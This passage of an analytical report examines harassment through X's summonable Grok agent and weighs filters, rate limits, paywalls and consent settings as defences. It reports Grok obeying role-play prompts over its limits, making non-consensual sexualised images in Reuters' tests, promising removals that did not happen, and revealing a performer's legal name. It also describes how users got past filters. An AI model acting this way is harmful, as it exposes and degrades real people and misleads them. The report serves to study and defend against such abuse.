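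The model could have missed cases or applied labels wrongly. Two research assistants checked 500 pairs, and the model's balanced accuracy averaged 0.767 across the labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real cases that a classifier finds and the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out, so guessing would score 0.5. Bobek and colleagues do not give a separate score for harassment, where small errors matter most because the label is so rare. If the model had wrongly applied it to one harmless request in 500, about half of the 680 harassment labels would be mistakes.

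Estimates vary even for the share of fact-checking requests, which are much easier to define. Bobek and colleagues put it at 17.8% and Mei and colleagues at 21.7%, while *@Grok Is This True?* gives 7.6% for Grok and Perplexity together. Openly hostile requests were probably below 1% of the total in spring 2025. Requests that could harm a target were more common, but these data are not enough to estimate by how much.

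### Asking Grok to take sides

Mei and colleagues studied Grok's role in conversations rather than the purpose of each request. They used a language model to assign Grok one of ten roles in 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025. The most common role, at 34.6%, was "Oracle", a source of information.

Three other roles involve disputes and together made up 42.8% of the exchanges. Grok was an "Advocate" in 19.4%, when a user wanted support for an opinion or argument, and a "Truth Arbiter" in 11.2%, when users wanted it to settle a contested claim. It was an "Adversary" in 12.2%, when it disagreed with a user, often the one who summoned it. Sometimes this happened because Grok sided with one person in a group argument and the others treated it as an opponent. The 12.2% is therefore not a measure of how often users summoned Grok to harass someone.

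The Advocate role is closer to harassment, because the summoner often wants help against somebody in the same thread. Most of these exchanges are probably ordinary arguments, and having a chatbot contradict you in public is not harassment. But people routinely summon Grok against other people, and an argument can become a pile-on if enough people join in.

The less common "Platform Insider" role made up about 3%. It covers questions about X and its users, including whether a person in a post has other social media accounts. Mei and colleagues saw many such questions under adult content, where users wanted to know more about a performer. Answers could expose performers like Siri Dahl, whose legal name Grok published.

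None of the ten roles is harassment. Mei and colleagues deliberately studied everyday uses, so their results can't confirm or contradict the 0.4%.

### What happens when users provoke Grok

Grok's replies rarely contain the kinds of toxicity that automatic filters recognise. Migliarini and colleagues had three people read all 366 replies that their program flagged, the 0.09% mentioned earlier. The program classed 150 as obscene, 63 as insults, 36 as sexually explicit and the other 117 as toxic in general. It flagged no threats or attacks on anyone's identity.

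Most of these replies followed one of two patterns. Some users told Grok to play a character, and it put that instruction ahead of its usual limits. Others swore at Grok or used aggressive slang, and it answered in the same style. Such replies can count as toxic without attacking anybody. In one, Grok swore while explaining why a dead animal's foot moves in boiling water.

Grok usually deflected users who were just trying to bait it. When one asked whether an AI could drink, it replied that it had no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes. Migliarini and colleagues base this finding on reading examples and do not report how often Grok deflected such users.

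The absence of threats shows how much this kind of sampling can miss. The dataset runs from March to early October 2025, so it includes 8 July, when users got Grok to write violent posts about Will Stancil. That month, however, the researchers collected only about 150 conversations in each six-hour period, and xAI was deleting the worst posts. They call their toxicity rate a conservative lower bound. Their program also covered only seven languages, leaving out Hindi and Arabic, which accounted for 11.6% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues sampled.

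### Does Grok shield people who correct falsehoods?

Letting Grok correct a false claim may spare users the insults that people who write their own corrections often get. In Caramancion's comparison, described earlier, 72% of the 50 self-written corrections drew a personal attack, and none of the 50 that relied on Grok did. Caramancion randomly drew ten self-written corrections and ten that relied on Grok from replies to false claims on each of five topics: elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change, and supposedly staged mass shootings. On every topic, between six and nine of the ten self-written corrections drew a personal attack.

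The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. With no attacks in 50 cases, the true rate for corrections made through Grok could plausibly be as high as 7%, while the rate for self-written corrections could be as low as 58%. The way the corrections were chosen is a bigger problem than the sample size.

The study included only corrections that got at least one reply. Many get none, so 72% overstates the risk of being insulted after posting a correction. For example, if 1,000 people post corrections, 50 get a reply and 36 of those get an insult, the risk is 3.6%.

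The same rule may have had the opposite effect on the other group, if Grok's own answer counted as the required reply. If only two of the 50 had received a human reply, finding no attacks would not be very surprising, even if people insulted Grok's users at the same 72% rate.

The milder wording of some requests to Grok may also explain part of the gap. Some hostility may have shifted to the chatbot, which the study would have missed because it counted only replies directed at the correction. Mei and colleagues found criticism of Grok in 7.9% of exchanges. Caramancion does not mention a second person checking which replies were attacks, and cautions that the result is an association and does not show why people used Grok.

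A stronger test would compare similarly worded corrections and include only those that a person had answered. Until someone runs that test, the shielding effect is plausible but its size is unknown. Any protection would also go to the summoner, who may not be the person under attack.

### Can targets use an agent in their own defence?

Some users call on Grok to counter abuse. Mei and colleagues saw people ask it to reproach a user who had posted hate speech or been otherwise abusive, and Grok usually did. Mei and colleagues do not say whether the people asking were targets or bystanders. In another case, a user noticed three accounts using the same unusual words and asked Grok whether they belonged to a bot network, which the target of a coordinated attack might well want to know.

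An agent can also defend someone by declining to support an accusation. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce a thread in which a user asked Grok how likely it was that the widow of Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist killed in September 2025, had been involved in his death. Grok put the likelihood at 0% and explained that investigators had found the suspect acted alone. The user asked whether it was lying and pointed out that most victims know their killer, but Grok did not change its answer. A count based only on requests would miss that this one, which could have spread a cruel rumour, led to a public rebuttal.

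Grok can also publicly confirm that somebody is telling the truth, which X's own correction system, Community Notes, can't do. Volunteers write the notes, but X displays only those that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren found that volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had asked Grok to check, none of which X displayed. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post to be true 51.4% of the time.

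This could matter a great deal to someone wrongly accused of lying. If the marathon runner really did break the course record, Grok could confirm it within minutes of a stranger questioning it. Even when a post does get a note, the note is slow to appear. The median time before the first helpful note was 21 hours among the posts that Bobek and colleagues studied.

Targets of altered photos had much less success. Grok's replies often included apologies and promises to remove images that then stayed up, and some women found that protesting in public brought more requests. A target who summons the agent also gives attackers another post to reply to. There are too few examples of self-defence to show how often it works.

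### How accurate are the verdicts?

Grok's verdict helps an innocent target only if the verdict is correct. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared the public bot with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren report newer figures from the same researchers, based on 188 posts and Grok 3, an older model. In that comparison, agreement was 57.9% between Grok and the fact-checkers and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

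Grok agreed with the professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other only slightly more often. Many of the posts must have been hard to judge, so the other 42% were not necessarily Grok's errors. Grok matched the professionals about as well as another fact-checker would have, but agreement doesn't establish that Grok or the fact-checkers were correct.

Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge some of the same posts. When it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Two models that draw on the same web pages can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that Grok was right than agreement with a person who has investigated the claim.

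Averages like these hide errors made during breaking news, when wrong answers are most dangerous and crowds often look for somebody to blame. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, writes that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but warns against trusting it at such times, when it has confidently spread falsehoods about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) described similar problems the previous summer.

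Private people probably fare worse than these tests suggest. The fact-checking requests in *@Grok Is This True?* were mainly about politics, economics and current events, on which Grok can usually find several reports. If someone accuses a café owner of cheating a supplier, there may be no reliable source on it, and the only pages that mention it could be her accusers' posts.

### When a small share is still a lot of people

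In autumn 2025 Grok posted an average of 13,088 replies an hour, or about 314,000 a day, according to Mei and colleagues. If 0.4% of those replies answered harassing requests, as in the spring, there were about 1,250 such replies a day, a rate of more than 450,000 a year. In the last week of August, users summoned Grok 7.1 million times, a spike that may have come from a marketing video. Limits on free accounts have since changed who can tag Grok, so today's numbers could be quite different.

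Those 1,250 requests are 0.4% of the total whether they target many people or few, but the effect on the people targeted differs. If each request concerned a different person, 1,250 people would each face one rude post, which most could probably ignore. If they all concerned the same 25 people, each would face fifty posts in a day, as many as drove the café owner off the platform.

Requests seem to cluster around the same posts. About 135,000 of the requests that Bobek and colleagues sampled were replies in existing threads, but the sample contained only 69,157 distinct posts that users had asked about. This isn't evidence of pile-ons, because many of those posts were popular and some users probably asked several questions in a row. It does mean that the number of requests can't be used as a count of the people they concern.

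Even an extreme attack on one person hardly changes the share of a platform's replies that are attacks. Stancil counted hundreds of violent or sexual posts about himself in a day. At Grok's autumn 2025 volume, 300 such posts would be about 0.1% of its daily replies.

The 54.4% can't offset the 0.4% either, because the benefits and harms fall on different people. Most of the benefit from Grok's answers goes to the summoners, who chose to ask. The targets made no such choice and gain nothing from a stranger's question about a film. The helpful majority is a good reason to keep public tagging, which many people use harmlessly. Deciding whether targets are adequately protected requires a different statistic, such as the number of people who were the subject of ten or more hostile requests in a day. An operator could calculate that from its own records, but outside researchers working from samples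 can't.

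## Can refusals and rate limits contain the harm?

The operator of a summonable agent can refuse requests or cap how many the agent serves. Refusal suits plainly abusive requests, such as a demand for a degrading picture of a classmate. It does much less when fifty strangers each ask for something mild, so operators might also want to limit volume.

### What a filter sees

Training and standing instructions lead the model to decline some requests. Separate programs, called filters or classifiers, can also block a request before the model receives it, or block the finished text or picture before the agent posts it.

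Simple filters that match words could have caught much of the abuse involving Grok, according to *Grok’d*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse. More than half of the requests CIR collected used similar or repeated language that served only to undress or degrade somebody, and dozens were nearly identical. CIR argues that a platform could block these requests without much effect on people making other images.

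Users learn to avoid blocked words. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit by Lefkowitz (2026) that examined 43 incidents in which Grok sexualised particular people, and identified substitute terms that got past its safeguards. Sometimes the wording of a request reveals almost nothing about its purpose. In 28.4% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, the user asked for a specific costume, typically by supplying a picture of it alongside a picture of the target. Both pictures may be ordinary, so a filter has to judge what combining them would produce.

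Filters that check finished text can also fail by flagging harmless posts. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 texts written by language models. It used the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Google's Perspective detector scored 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from the newer GPT-4.

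Much of that drop came from swearing. Of GPT-4's harmless texts, 53% contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective correctly passed only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current detectors, but a detector can evidently lose accuracy when the text comes from a different model. These detectors are also designed to find attacks on people's identity, such as their race or religion, so a joke about a café owner's manners would be outside the scope of even an accurate one.

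### Why small steps get through

Suppose an image filter scores each new picture from 0 to 1 according to how much more sexualised it is than the previous one, and blocks anything above 0.5. A user makes four successive edits to a photo a stranger posted, each scoring 0.2, and all four pass. If the changes add up, the last picture would score 0.8 against the original photo, and the filter would have blocked it as a single edit.

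The conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed included, on average, about three of their eleven types of edit, though some users may have requested all their edits in one message. Fontana and colleagues argue that filters for sexual keywords or nudity would miss much of this.

A filter can follow one user's four edits through a single thread, but it can't do this for a pile-on like the café owner's, because each request comes from a different person.

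### Checking the whole conversation before publication

To catch gradual edits, an operator would have to check the conversation after the agent has made its reply but before it posts it. The check would work roughly like this:

1. Collect the original post, any earlier edits, the new request, any attached pictures and the draft reply.
2. Judge whether the draft shows or discusses a real person other than the summoner.
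3. Compare the draft with the original photo or post, rather than with the last edit.
4. Publish it, refuse, or hold it for a person to review.

Fontana and colleagues effectively ran much of this check after the fact. Their AI model flagged 2,643 image conversations, and a researcher confirmed 1,526 of them as abuse. If X had used the same model to screen images before posting them, it would have blocked those 1,526 images and 1,117 others, some of which were probably borderline. The 1,117 were about 2.3% of the images that weren't confirmed as abuse.

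That error rate is tolerable for a feature that edits photos of strangers, and the check would need only modest computing power. The researchers ran the model on two high-end Nvidia chips. Only 2.5% of the conversations they collected contained images, so an operator could check every image without slowing down most replies. The gate would probably perform worse in practice because users would adapt to it. Nobody knows exactly how many cases the model missed.

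Checking first matters because Grok replies within seconds or minutes, while removal is slow. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that X's first figures met these targets, but that Ofcom still doubted how well X's removal tools worked. X did worse with sexual images in a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues cite. After three weeks, it had removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, though it quickly removed images reported for copyright.

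### What the developers say, and what their chatbots did

xAI's rules put most of the weight on the user. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), its terms state that users are responsible for what Grok produces, and X applies its own rules to posts regardless of whether AI made them. On 3 January 2026, Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI has also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code of practice, which commits it to identifying risks that include non-consensual intimate images.

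Meta told Reuters that it firmly opposed making or sharing non-consensual intimate images and that its AI tools would not comply with requests for them. OpenAI said that it had safeguards and was monitoring how people used its products. All three companies disapprove of this abuse, but Meta made a promise about how its tools would behave, while xAI's rules mainly provide for punishing users afterwards.

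For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok to alter fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, using invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

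A second round on 27 and 28 January produced images for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok. With so few prompts, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Across both rounds, Grok's response described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In other failures, it returned a generic error, did not respond, or generated an image of someone else.

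ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the identical or nearly identical prompts, which is good evidence that xAI could have built a chatbot that refused them too. But the reporters were probing the limits of xAI's chatbot, so their results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users succeeded.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), an October story about Ofcom's inquiry into X, repeated the consent result. The result came from Reuters, though it is sometimes attributed to Ofcom. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated the same day, contains no finding about consent, and Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

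### How well did the January restrictions work?

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall had started a few days earlier, and X was just announcing its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing.

AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. The timing makes it hard to tell which ones worked, because the share had already fallen by the day X announced its rule on clothing. X may have been filtering requests before it said so. The paywall may also have changed who was asking, or people may have lost interest in the trend after two weeks of headlines. The figure covers invented people as well as real ones, so it doesn't measure abuse directly.

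The restrictions did not stop the abuse. Fontana and colleagues' cases all date from at least five weeks after the second restriction, and all came from the public account that it covered. Requests for bikinis or other swimwear, the clothing that X's announcement named, appeared in only 5.2% of those cases, or about 80. Requests for sexualised outfits in general appeared in 54.1%. A filter that recognised swimwear better than other revealing clothes would produce this pattern, but without comparable data from early January, the pattern could also reflect what users wanted.

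Private use of Grok was even less restricted. AI Forensics reported that people could still make sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January, and found far more explicit material from xAI's separate image tool than from the public account. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) shows that the problem lasted until June. Punto Informatico reported that by October the Grok app no longer let people with UK internet addresses view, make or share pornographic content. Users can get around this block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

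The public account therefore improved more than the rest of Grok. This helps targets, because a picture made in a private chat doesn't appear under their own posts. But anyone can still make one in private and upload it, as people did before Grok existed.

### Three ways to count requests

A rate limit caps how many requests an agent serves in a period. The operator has to choose what to count, and each choice fails to limit a different attack.

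| Limit | Example | What it restrains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per summoner | 20 requests a day from one account | One person who attacks again and again | Fifty people who ask once each, or one person with many accounts |
| Per target | 10 replies a day about one person | A pile-on against somebody the system can identify | A single severe image, a slow campaign, or a person whom nobody names |
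| Per thread | 20 agent replies beneath one post | A crowd gathering under one post | The same crowd quoting the post, since each quote can start a new thread |

A limit per summoner does almost nothing against a pile-on like the café owner's, in which each person asks only once.

A limit per target would have stopped most of them. Identifying the target is hard, but an operator could instead count the requests made in reply to each author's posts. AI Forensics found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of these, the person summoning it was not the author of the original post. This kind of limit would protect the café owner without recognising her face or name, but it would not protect the marathon runner, whose photo somebody else posted, unless the system could also match her across posts.

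Image abuse needs a different remedy, because one picture can do serious harm. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, the two people who appeared most often were each in 28 conversations over 37 days, less than one a day. A cap of ten requests a day would not have protected them unless many more cases were missing from the sample. Most other targets appeared far less often. To protect these people, the limit would have to be zero, which amounts to a refusal.

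Limits per target or per thread can also be abused. If an agent answers only twenty requests a day about a politician, supporters can use them up each morning with friendly questions. Attackers could use up a thread's limit in the same way, so that a target who asks the agent to correct a false accusation gets no reply. An operator could partly prevent this by always letting people summon the agent under their own posts.

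### What a cap would have done to the confirmed cases

Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users. By a rough estimate, if X had limited each user to one abusive image, 839 cases would have remained and 687 (45%) would not have happened. No limit that allows everyone a first request could have prevented more of the sampled cases.

Nobody would cap every user at one image for life, but X could get the same result by suspending users from image-making after a first confirmed case. This would leave most users unaffected, because the 839 were only 4.2% of the 19,998 who asked for an image. The 45% figure is generous because it depends on X spotting the first case at once and the user never returning.

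An ordinary daily cap would have achieved much less. The nine most active users made 309 of the images, about a fifth of the total, but they averaged only 34 each over 37 days, slightly less than one a day in the sample. A limit of 20 requests a day would hardly have affected them unless they also used Grok heavily for other things.

The sample is incomplete, however, so it can make repeat offenders look like one-time offenders. The researchers collected about 55,000 conversations a day, while Grok was posting about 314,000 replies a day the previous autumn. If its volume was similar in February and March, they collected roughly one in six. Suppose a user made five abusive images and each had a one-in-six chance of appearing in the sample. There is a 40% chance that none would appear, a 40% chance that exactly one would, and a 20% chance that two or more would, so the user is twice as likely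 to be recorded as a one-time offender as a repeat offender.

Many of the 669 users who appeared only once in the sample may have committed abuse several times. Suspending users after their first case would have prevented more than 45% of the actual abuse, and perhaps much more. The sample isn't enough to determine how much, because Grok's volume that winter is unknown.

New accounts would weaken a per-account limit. To make the same 309 images at one per account, the nine heaviest users would have needed 300 more accounts. If each needed its own $8 subscription, that would cost $2,400 for the sampled images alone. If accounts were free, users would need only the time to create them. Fontana and colleagues conclude that restrictions aimed at repeat requesters could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. That seems right, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on how hard it is to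 return with a new account.

### The paywall as a rate limit

A subscription requirement is a rate limit of zero for everyone who doesn't pay. AI Forensics found that verified users, most of whom pay, made 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. The actual fall was probably smaller because other users could subscribe, but Conger and colleagues found that the number of images did fall significantly.

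Lefkowitz objected in an audit that the paywall monetised the feature without addressing the underlying risk. AI Forensics made the same complaint, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called putting the feature behind a paywall, rather than removing it, a business model. Later evidence supports the objection about risk. X had restricted image-making through the public account to paying subscribers before Fontana and colleagues began collecting data, so all 839 users in their study should have been subscribers.

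The money matters less than the objection suggests, because 839 subscriptions at $8 each bring in only about $6,700 a month. The sample misses some abusers, and some may pay for a more expensive tier, but X would have lost very little revenue by suspending all of these users. Payment also makes it easier for X to recognise somebody who returns under a new name. X could have used the paywall to limit repeat abuse effectively, but the persistence of the nine heaviest users suggests that it did not do this well.

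The paywall might deter pile-ons in text more than abusive images. Someone who wants to make one joke about a stranger has little reason to pay $8, but someone who has spent a month making abusive images may think it worth the money. This is an inference, because no published count compares pile-ons before and after X limited tagging to subscribers in March. The paywall also restricts targets, who can't summon the agent to correct a false claim unless they subscribe, even when the people making the claim can.

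### What Twitch's bots show about new accounts

The 2021 hate raids on Twitch are a useful test of these limits because the attackers had many accounts. Most of the bots sent only one message, so a per-account rate limit would have stopped almost nothing. Refusing messages from accounts less than three days old would have stopped about a quarter of the bots, but attackers could have avoided that rule by creating the accounts a week earlier.

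A per-channel limit suits these raids better because dozens of bots often arrived within seconds. A sudden burst of first-time visitors is a clear sign of a raid in a small channel, but a weaker one in a channel that has just appeared on the site's front page.

In late September 2021 Twitch let streamers require people to verify a phone number or email address before chatting. A phone number costs more to replace than an email address, so requiring one made each disposable account more expensive, as a subscription does on X. Streamers under attack could accept some inconvenience for their viewers while others kept their chats open. Han and colleagues collected their messages that same month, too early to measure whether the change reduced raids.

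The lesson from Twitch only partly applies to a summonable agent. Attackers there needed many accounts because each bot pasted in a message and left. A single account can summon an agent repeatedly and get a different insult each time, so a limit per summoner is more useful than it was on Twitch. The long, personal campaigns against some streamers would have continued whatever Twitch changed in its chat.

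### When a burst is legitimate

Many people sometimes have good reason to ask about the same person at once. Suppose a mayor announces that the town's water is safe after a chemical spill, and within an hour 400 residents tag the agent beneath the announcement to ask whether it is true. A limit of 20 replies per thread would leave 380 of them without an answer and spare the mayor the scrutiny the announcement deserves.

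Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. Any limit that doesn't account for this use would harm public fact-checking more than it would reduce harassment, at least in threads about officials.

An operator could exempt requests about public officials from its limits, but it would need to identify officials reliably. Fontana and colleagues' AI model got people's public roles wrong about half the time, and mistaking a private person for a public figure would remove protection from those who most need it. Exempting fact-checking requests instead would let people evade the limits by phrasing a false rumour as a question.

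A better approach is to limit the agent's public posts rather than its answers. After the first few replies in the mayor's thread, the agent could send each new summoner a private answer or a link to its existing public one. All 400 residents would learn whether the water was safe, and the mayor would get only a handful of notifications. The café owner would also get a handful instead of fifty, and people who tagged the agent mainly to humiliate her would lose most of their audience.

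The drawback is that a wrong first answer would reach everybody, so the agent would need to update it when better information appeared. An operator could choose a cap on public replies by testing different caps on its own past threads, then reading a sample of the threads that reached each cap to see how many were pile-ons and how many were people asking about the water.

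## Can the target's consent be built in?

Refusals and caps leave every decision to the operator. A consent rule would give the target some say, for instance by making the agent check for permission before it edits someone's photo. Platforms already have several consent rules, but most require permission from someone other than the target.

### Three people who could be asked

The summoner, the poster, and the person shown or named might each reasonably expect a say in what an agent does with a photo or a claim. Someone who posts a selfie is both the poster and the person shown. In the marathon thread, one user posted the runner's picture, another asked Grok about it, and the runner did neither.

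X's terms of service are an agreement with the poster. Roboin quotes the clause in which users license X to "adapt, modify, publish" their content for any purpose, and concludes that editing another user's picture with Grok is probably allowed but unwise. That licence can cover the poster's own rights in a photo, but the runner never agreed to it, and the person who photographed her had no authority to agree for her.

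### Whose invitation do the bot rules require?

X requires developers' bots to have the consent of anyone they automatically reply to, and X's *Automation rules* (2026) extend this to anyone the reply mentions. Tagging the bot counts as an invitation, but following its account does not. The bot may send only one reply per interaction, and a bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's written approval first. The rules do not mention Grok, so it is unclear whether X applies them to its own agent.

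A rule meant to spare people unwanted contact still doesn't require a bot to get the café owner's permission to write about her. If a stranger asks the bot about her in another thread, the easiest way for its developer to comply is to leave out her username, so she gets no notification and may never learn about the reply.

One clause does protect the person under discussion, by barring automated accounts from posting private or confidential information about anyone without that person's express authorisation. An outside developer's bot that published Siri Dahl's legal name, as Grok did, would apparently have broken this rule. X's developer guide also bars apps from profiling or tracking users without consent and from inferring things such as their health, politics or sexuality. Guessing a café owner's character from her old posts, as one of the fifty strangers asked an agent to do, comes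 close to profiling.

On Bluesky, a bot needs only the summoner's invitation. Bluesky's *Bots*, a guide for developers, asks that bots like, repost or reply only if the user has tagged them, and warns that other bots may be taken for spam. *Build an Agent*, a newer tutorial for AT Protocol, the open system on which Bluesky runs, doesn't repeat that request. Its sample agent is a fortune teller that checks for mentions every minute and answers any account that tags it. The sample code sends the language model only the text of the mention, so the agent can't see the post the summoner is replying to. A summoner could still put a neighbour's name in the mention and get a public prophecy about her.

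Hachyderm, a server on the Mastodon network, goes further. Its *Bot and Post Automation* says that users may "summon" a bot only by including its handle, and that the bot must not keep answering a thread because somebody tagged it once. It also requires opt-in consent before a bot uses anyone's data, even public data. Read literally, this would stop an agent from searching a target's old posts for material unless she had agreed. Rundle, in *So you want to make a fediverse bot?*, similarly says that bots on the wider family of networks that includes Mastodon should not interact with accounts that have not actively consented. A rule as strict as Hachyderm's would be hard to apply on X, because many of Grok's useful answers depend on searching public posts.

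### X's setting for photos

When X put an edit button on other people's pictures in December 2025, posters had no setting to turn it off. Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* tested a rumour that switching off Grok's personalisation would remove the button, and found that it did not. Posting a picture as a GIF did remove it, but anyone could still take a screenshot. Pretoria News (2026) explained that opting out of AI training on X did not stop other people from prompting Grok with a user's images. One user quoted in PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) moved her cartoons and daily German word to Bluesky.

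In March 2026, X added a setting called "block modifications by Grok". Social Media Today reported it first. According to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, X made no announcement, and users simply noticed it in the iPhone app. Weatherbed (2026), in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, describes how to find it:

1. Add a picture to a new post in the iPhone app.
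2. Tap the paintbrush at the bottom right of the thumbnail.
3. Tap the flag at the bottom right of the editing bar.
4. Turn on the setting.

According to AI Productivity's *X Lets You Block Grok From Editing Your Photos*, the option to block Grok's edits is beside the content warnings for nudity and violence, and the poster has to turn it on separately for each picture. Weatherbed could not find the option on X's website or for pictures that were already online.

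According to the small print, the setting prevents @Grok from modifying the content, and Weatherbed found that it does nothing more. With the setting on, paying subscribers could not edit a picture by tagging Grok under it, which free users already couldn't do. But someone with a free account could press and hold the same picture in the iPhone app, open it in the Grok app and edit it there. Weatherbed could also save the picture, upload the copy to the same thread and tag Grok under the copy to edit it. The protection applies only to the original upload, so whoever uploads a copy decides whether Grok may edit it.

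The setting still has some value, because tagging puts an edited picture directly into the target's thread. But it can't help the marathon runner, because only the person who posted her photo can turn it on.

X has apparently not extended the setting to older photos or to the other ways of editing. In June, about three months after the setting appeared, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that new research showed users could still make fake nudes with Grok.

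### What blocking Grok does

X users can block the @grok account the way they can block any other. According to X's help page on blocking, a blocked account cannot reply to, like or repost the blocker's posts, and the blocker gets no notifications from it. The blocked account can still see the blocker's public posts, a change X made in 2024, as ABC News' *You may have blocked someone on X* reported.

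Roboin's *Grok not replying on X* (2026) found that Grok's account follows the same rules as a normal one, so a person who blocks it gets no reply when they tag it. It is less clear whether the block still applies when a stranger tags Grok beneath the blocker's post. According to the help page, a blocked account cannot reply to the blocker, but Grok would be replying to the stranger. If so, the block would not apply, which fits the experience of Mikomi, the costume performer, who blocked Grok without stopping the edits. Blocking may even leave a target less informed, since Grok's posts would continue but she would no longer be notified of them.

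Restricting replies works better. If a poster limits replies to accounts they follow and doesn't follow Grok, Grok can't answer there. Most strangers can't reply either, so they can't summon it in that thread. Limiting replies to verified accounts gives much less protection, because Grok has a gold badge and paying subscribers have blue ones. Those subscribers are the people X allows to request image edits by tagging. Even the strictest option doesn't prevent someone from quoting the post and tagging Grok in the quote, and it also blocks replies from friendly strangers.

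### Meta's three days of consent by default

Meta tried a setting for whole accounts in July 2026. Its Muse Image tool let people mention any public Instagram account and get AI pictures based on that account's photos (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*). The tool was not a summonable agent in the full sense, because people used it in Meta's assistant rather than in a public thread. But mentioning a person's account was enough to make that person the subject.

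Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, reports that the tool included public accounts by default and that Meta withdrew it after three days. Account owners could opt out under "Sharing and Re-use" in the Instagram app, according to NBC Palm Springs' *How to Stop Instagram AI From Using Your Photos* (2026). This was better than X's setting in that one switch covered every picture, but owners had to know about a tool that had existed for only a few days.

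*Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the talent agency CAA and many ordinary users objected to the feature. Allegra Spender, an independent member of Australia's parliament, complained that Meta had automatically opted people in. Meta said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, and that the feature had "missed the mark" (*Meta muzzles Muse*, AdNews, 2026).

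Meta evidently considered an opt-out a form of control, but its critics disagreed. Neither position accounts for pictures of other people on a user's account. For example, a father who left the setting on would have agreed on behalf of everyone in his holiday photos.

### Four designs and four cases

Operators could build consent into an agent in several ways. An opt-out rule lets the agent write about or depict a person unless they object, while an opt-in rule requires their agreement first. Consent by type of action sets a different default for each kind of request, so editing a face might need permission and checking a fact might not. Likeness matching compares a face in a picture with faces on file to find out whose permission to look for, so it has to be combined with one of the other rules.

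The table applies each design to four cases.

| Case | Opt-out | Opt-in | Consent by type of action | Likeness matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's selfie | Protects her only if she finds the setting | Protects her until she agrees | Blocks edits, but users can ask about her caption | Could catch copies that others upload |
| A photo of her that someone else posted | She may have no account and no setting | Protects her if the agent needs permission from the person shown, not the poster | The same as opt-in for edits | Could find her, if the operator has her face on file |
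| A politician's disputed claim | The politician can stop the check | Nobody can check until the politician agrees | The check goes ahead | Adds nothing |
| A person who has died | Only relatives could object | No edits, unless relatives can agree | Relatives decide on edits, and facts stay open | Needs relatives to supply pictures |

The default matters most for the selfie. Suppose 1,000 people post selfies and 50 of them change a privacy setting. An opt-out protects at most 50 people, while an opt-in protects at least 950. The opt-in would also stop a few harmless edits, such as a friend adding a party hat. The agent could ask the person in the photo to approve each edit, but then fifty strangers could each send her a request, and the requests would become a pile-on. Silence would have to count as a refusal, and strangers' requests should not trigger notifications.

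With an opt-in, the agent also doesn't need to know who is in the picture. To respect an opt-out, it would have to identify the runner in the marathon photo, because otherwise it can't tell whether she has objected. An agent that refuses to edit any real person by default only needs to recognise that the picture shows a real person who has not agreed. That is still not easy, as Fontana and colleagues' reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, but it is much easier than identifying a stranger. If the picture shows two people, as in 11.6% of the cases Fontana and colleagues confirmed, both would have to agree.

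Somebody who agrees to one kind of edit hasn't agreed to every kind. Some users treated Mikomi's own erotic pictures as permission to make more, and a consent rule that recorded only yes or no would make the same mistake likely. A useful record would list what the target allows, who may ask for it and when the permission ends. The target should also be able to withdraw permission, although that would not remove copies that other people had already saved.

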